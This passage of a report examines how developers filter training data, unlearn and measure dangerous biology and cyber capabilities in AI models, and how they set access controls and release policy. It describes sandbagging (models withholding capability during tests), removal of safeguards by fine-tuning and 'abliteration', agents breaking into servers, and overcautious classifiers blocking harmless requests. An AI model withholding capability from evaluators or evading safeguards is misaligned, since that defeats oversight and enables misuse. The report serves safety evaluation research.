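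Restricting a model's factual knowledge can also make its answers misleading. When asked about dry lips, one of Rathi and Radford's models, which had medicine filtered out of its training data, answered that they could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A refusal would be better for a worried person. A model without knowledge of virology might mislead a nursing student in the same way.

The loss can also spread to neighbouring subjects, as it did with the strict filter in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that general benchmarks don't detect. They did not settle where a developer should draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable biology, and used the existing WMDP test instead.

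Training on one restricted subject may also improve a model's performance on others. GRAM did better than filtering on the subjects it was meant to keep, and Roland and colleagues suggest that training on all four restricted subjects helped the model with each of them. This is probably not the whole explanation, because LoRA also beat filtering on those subjects even though each adapter learned from only one. If training on one subject does help with others, a filtered model with only virology added back would be slightly less useful to a virologist than a model trained on everything.

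Safeguards that stop a model from using supplied documents could impair legitimate use even more. A virologist might paste her own abstract into a prompt and ask for a summary, which requires the same ability that circuit breaking disrupts. In O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, a wrong answer counts as a success for the safeguard, even though she would need a correct one.

Most proposals for reducing these drawbacks would give different users different capabilities. Rathi and Radford, for example, would keep a fully capable model for trusted users. Their results indicate that a developer could make it by training the public, filtered model on the removed text. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving verified users access to specialised knowledge and using small modules inside the model to help detect risky answers. It does not settle how to verify users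 or define the categories of risk. *Position* (2026) argues for treating capability control as a goal separate from alignment. It also predicts that control will remain imperfect, partly because the same knowledge can be used for good or harm.

Access controls help only the people who can get verified. A virologist at a university probably can, but a student or an independent security researcher may have no institution to vouch for them.

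## How each step depends on the other two

Suppose a developer plans to release an open-weight language model that should not help a beginner produce a known biological weapon. The developer has to define that threat, choose a test for it, label the training data, train the model and measure what the model learned. If the model has too much dangerous knowledge, the developer tries to remove it, measures again and decides whether to release the weights. Each decision relies on earlier ones, so an early mistake can go undetected in every later check.

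### From the threat to the filter

To define the threat, the developer has to decide which people the model might help and how much harm counts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) does this for trials that measure how much a model helps people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Every scenario involves an attack that would cause at least 100 casualties. Participants need some technical education, and the trials exclude people with no relevant skills and people with moderate or high skills. A model could therefore do little for these participants and still greatly help a trained biologist.

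Some developers define the attacker less precisely or not at all. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) surveys the safety policies of twelve developers and finds gaps in how they describe attackers, especially for radiological and nuclear threats. Without a clear description of the attacker, a tester can't tell how much effort to put into elicitation, because a beginner might only type questions into the model, while a well-funded group could fine-tune it.

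WMDP is used as a proxy for the threat, but it tests only knowledge. Someone planning a biological attack would also have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says it is very hard to test the risk from end to end, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it.

Next, the developer labels the training data. The developer wants to remove the text that produces the capability, but a filter removes text about a subject. A general guide to growing cells might teach a beginner something essential without containing any term on the blocklist, while a news story about a virus might teach nothing useful. Finding out which text matters is hard because experiments with pretraining data are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global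 AI Safety Research Priorities*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the many languages of internet text as another difficulty. A blocklist of English terms may let through the same facts in Russian.

The filter and the test can also miss the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, drew on the same collection of papers for their blocklist, their test and their adversarial fine-tuning. Suppose a threat involves ten areas of knowledge and such a collection covers only six. The filter removes nearly all text on those six, and the test covers only those six, so the score falls to chance even though the model has learned the other four. Fine-tuning on the same papers would not reveal this either, because the tester would measure recovery with the same questions. To find the gap, the developer needs a second test, written by people who worked from the threat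 rather than from the collection.

Training data can also distort a test in the other direction. If the data contain the test's answers, the model may score well from memory. A filter that happens to remove those answers would then lower the score without making the model worse at the real task.

### Three explanations of a low score

After training, the developer finds that the model scores near chance. The model may never have learned the material, later training may have suppressed what it learned, or it may be withholding what it knows (sandbagging). The table shows what to expect if only one of these explanations is true. Fine-tuning here means training on correct material about the restricted subject.

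| Explanation | Better prompting | Brief fine-tuning | Long fine-tuning | Comparison with a model trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Little change, unless the prompt contains the facts | Small gain, mostly on what the new text covers | Gradual gain as the model learns the subject | Both learn at about the same speed |
| Suppressed | Usually a small gain, occasionally a large one | Large jump, including on facts missing from the new text | Early return to the original level, then slower gains | Recovers much faster than the filtered model |
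| Withheld | Anything from no change to full recovery, depending on why the model holds back | Large jump after a few correct answers to the same task, perhaps none after answers to other tasks | Usually full recovery, unless the model also holds back during training | Recovers much faster, or without any training if the tester finds the trigger |

Brief fine-tuning best separates the first explanation from the other two, whereas all three kinds of model can keep scoring low whatever the prompt.

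Suppression and withholding are hard to tell apart, but the difference hardly matters for an open release, because the downloaded file contains the capability either way. It matters more for judging the earlier steps. If the model was already withholding its ability when the developer first measured it, that measurement was too low. The developer may then see no reason to attempt removal, or may credit the removal method with a low score it did not cause.

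Real models can also fit more than one row. Suppose a filter removed part of a subject and unlearning suppressed what remained. The model scores 26%, compared with 65% for an unrestricted model. After 20 steps of fine-tuning, its score jumps to 45% and then rises slowly. The jump recovers 19 of the 39 missing points, so suppression probably caused about half of the loss. This estimate is rough because some of the jump may come from learning the test's format.

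### A model that never saw the material

To interpret the results of unlearning, a developer needs to know how a model without the knowledge would behave. That model's score is the right target, rather than chance. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still scored 34% to 35% on the robust WMDP questions, where guessing would score 25%. If unlearning brought the unfiltered model down to 25%, it would be doing worse than a model that had never seen the material. That would suggest damage or suppression, even though the lower score looks better.

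A model trained on filtered data gives the target score for unlearning and shows how quickly a model without the knowledge learns it. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, a model relearned biology in 50 steps after RMU, while a strictly filtered model took 350 steps to learn it, a ratio of 0.14. A ratio near 1 would mean that the unlearned model learned biology about as slowly as one that had never seen it.

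Comparing an unlearned model with one trained on filtered data is a reliable check on removal only if the filter worked well. If the filter missed a tenth of the relevant text, the filtered model will have learned some of the subject, and an unlearned model can match it while still retaining some knowledge. The developer has to judge the filter with a test that may also have gaps.

Cost is the larger obstacle, because a filtered model requires another pretraining run. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models the gold standard for giving different users different capabilities, but consider this prohibitively expensive for frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models each took about 3.14 × 10²² operations to train. At the processor speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume for their recovery tests, training each model would take about 26,000 processor-hours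 and cost $104,000. A model with 100 times as many parameters and 50 times as much training text would need 5,000 times the computation and cost about $520 million.

A developer who could pay for this would still have little reason to do it just for comparison, because it could release the filtered model and skip unlearning. The comparison is more useful in research on smaller models. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models partly so that others could study unlearning. A researcher can apply a new method to the unfiltered model and check whether it then behaves like the filtered one. A company with a much larger model then has to assume that the method works equally well there.

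### How much a clean result is worth

A test's value depends on how often it detects a capability that is present. Suppose a capability has a 20% chance of surviving an attempt to remove it, and a test detects a surviving capability 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 200 would still have the capability, and the test would catch 140 of them and miss 60. The 800 models without the capability would also get a clean result, so 60 of the 860 models with clean results, or 7.0%, would still have it.

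In general, if p is the chance before the test and d is the detection rate, the chance that the capability remains after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With a detection rate of 95%, the test misses 10 of the 200 models, and 10 out of 810 is 1.2%. Better elicitation can therefore make a removal claim about six times as strong without any change to the removal method.

The result also depends on the starting figure of 20%, which should come from what researchers know about the method. Fine-tuning has reversed most unlearning methods, so 50% might be a more sensible starting figure for them. A clean result would then leave a chance of 23% with the weaker test and 4.8% with the better one.

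A tester can only estimate the detection rate, for example by hiding a capability in 20 models and counting how many the test catches. If it catches 14, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. If the chance that a model still has the capability was 20% before the test, a clean result could lower it to between 2.9% and 12%. This range assumes that a capability that unlearning failed to remove is as easy to find as one that researchers hid on purpose.

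Repeating a test helps only if the second attempt can detect what the first missed. If two independent tests with 70% detection rates both found nothing, the chance that the capability remains would fall from 20% to 2.2%. If both tests leave out the same four areas of knowledge, the second adds almost nothing.

### Capability thresholds

Large developers have written some of these decisions into policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twenty companies have agreed to publish frontier safety policies, and that twelve had done so by December 2025. These policies commonly include capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

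*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave low marks to twelve such policies. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Many of the commitments are so vague that outsiders can't predict what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its word.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

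The evidence for CB-1 includes scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above Anthropic's mark of 0.80 for notable capability. The model also scored 0.58 on a test that combines virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic also tested whether the model can design DNA that evades synthesis companies' screening, but plans to drop this test. Anthropic doubts that a good score means a design would work biologically, and the automatic grading may reject some valid designs and accept useless ones.

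Refusals would have lowered some of these scores, so Anthropic ran the affected tests on an earlier version of the model without safety training. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small share of the biology tasks, but Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions.

The decision on CB-2 relied more on judgement. In one exercise, biologists worked with specialists in language models on a plan to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. Those teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that the model can make up for much of the missing expertise. But Anthropic also says that the model offers few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes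 mistakes that only an expert would notice. No expert who tested the model rated its help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist.

OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra in stages. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

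According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the training data might have included relevant answers (contamination), so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

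Both companies tightened safeguards before they were certain. This requires much weaker evidence than showing that a capability is absent, because a few successes are enough to raise concern, but a model may still have the capability however many times it fails. As a result, legitimate users face more restrictions than they would if the company knew the capability was missing.

### One model, several levels of access

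GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Isabella Duan and colleagues, August 2026) sorts current safeguards into five practices. Developers change the model itself by filtering pretraining data and applying post-training techniques. Once the model is in service, they monitor use and control access. They also evaluate the model before deployment, and the results inform both the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards. An evaluation that misses a capability can therefore lead a developer to make the other safeguards too weak.

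OpenAI and Anthropic rely mainly on access controls and classifiers for their most capable closed models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in these fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable's classifiers and admits that they will block some harmless requests. Fable still lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders need to do as well as attackers.

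With the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's service instead automatically passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Users who made these requests got answers from a model that was worse at the task, even though Anthropic had removed no capability from Fable. This works only while Anthropic controls the service. Someone who stole the weights would have the full capability, so Anthropic counts security against theft among its protections for models at CB-1.

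OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. On the company's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers have to catch what the model doesn't refuse. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. OpenAI planned to give advanced cybersecurity access first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It released the model on 3 September. *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level.

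Access controls let a company keep a useful capability and adjust its safeguards when someone finds a way around them. But Bengio and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI models, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

### Biology models with open weights

Open-weight biology models rely mainly on filtering their training data, partly because a model that only completes sequences can't refuse requests as a chat model can. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins.

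Both filters are based on a judgement about which viruses matter. Evo 2's filter, for example, leaves in viruses that infect only bacteria, which is reasonable if the threat is human disease. It would be a poor filter for a developer worried about general skill at designing viruses, since a model might learn some of that skill from those viruses.

Fine-tuning can undo such filters, and it did so for less than $80 in the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained. They note that no benchmark yet links scores on such biological tasks to actual risk. A developer can therefore show that a filter worked without knowing whether it made the model safe enough to release. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that developers may also have to restrict access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. Restricting data looks promising because their models could not predict a viral family well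 without training on its sequences. But most of the relevant sequences are already public, so new controls would mainly help with data that researchers have not yet published.

### Should open release require lasting removal?

Governments could forbid developers to publish the weights of a powerful model unless dangerous capabilities stay absent when testers try to restore them. Current practice is far from this standard. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation approaches the paper proposes, and most met none.

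The reason for such a rule is that a developer can't take back a published model. Guerra's team at RAND evaluated several open-weight models with capabilities close to the frontier and found that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. CBS News reports that searching for "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals someone has removed, brings up more than 8,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Someone who tests only the released model learns little about these versions.

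Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is most concerned about biology. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports his argument that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building defences would take years. He opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed.

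Some supporters of open models would accept tests too. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving American AI companies an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Such an evaluation could approve a model that still has a dual-use capability if the overall risk is low, which a requirement for lasting removal would not allow.

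The main objection is that perhaps no useful model would pass. Guerra calls tamper-resistant safeguards the ideal but doubts whether developers will ever achieve them. A rule requiring complete tamper resistance would in effect ban the open release of any model capable enough to cause concern. It would also single out open models, even though people get around the safeguards on closed ones too. RAND's own strategy combines safeguards on AI models with screening of DNA orders, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace who carried it out.

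A ban would also have drawbacks. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need models as good as the attackers'. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed Claude models had misclassified its investigation as an attack and blocked parts of it. Both sides have commercial interests. Critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the risks to hold back cheaper competitors, while Google, which signed the letter, releases open-weight models of its own.

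Others object that the rule is based on the wrong thing. Microsoft and NVIDIA argue in a joint paper, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that risk depends not only on open weights but also on how people use a model and what safeguards surround it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a release decision. Beam's developers rated the cyber risk of their open-weight model as "Limited", partly because it adds little to tools that people already have and partly because defenders benefit.

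Comparing a model with what is already available makes sense for a single release, since withholding the model would achieve little if people can already download an equally capable one. But if every developer reasons this way, each new model may be only slightly more capable than the last, so each release looks harmless while the capabilities of freely available models keep rising. A fixed threshold would prevent this, though it would also block some models that add almost nothing to the risk.

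Any such rule would need to state how much effort a removal has to withstand. If the limit were $50 of computing, some of the filtered protein models might pass. At $1,000, none of those tested so far would, assuming the attacker has the data. The rule would also need to name the test, and a developer could satisfy the rule with a filter that works only on the areas the test covers.

The case for requiring lasting removal is strongest for narrow biological knowledge, because filtering has at least some effect and few users need what it removes. The case is much weaker for hacking, because a model may learn it from ordinary code and defenders need it too.
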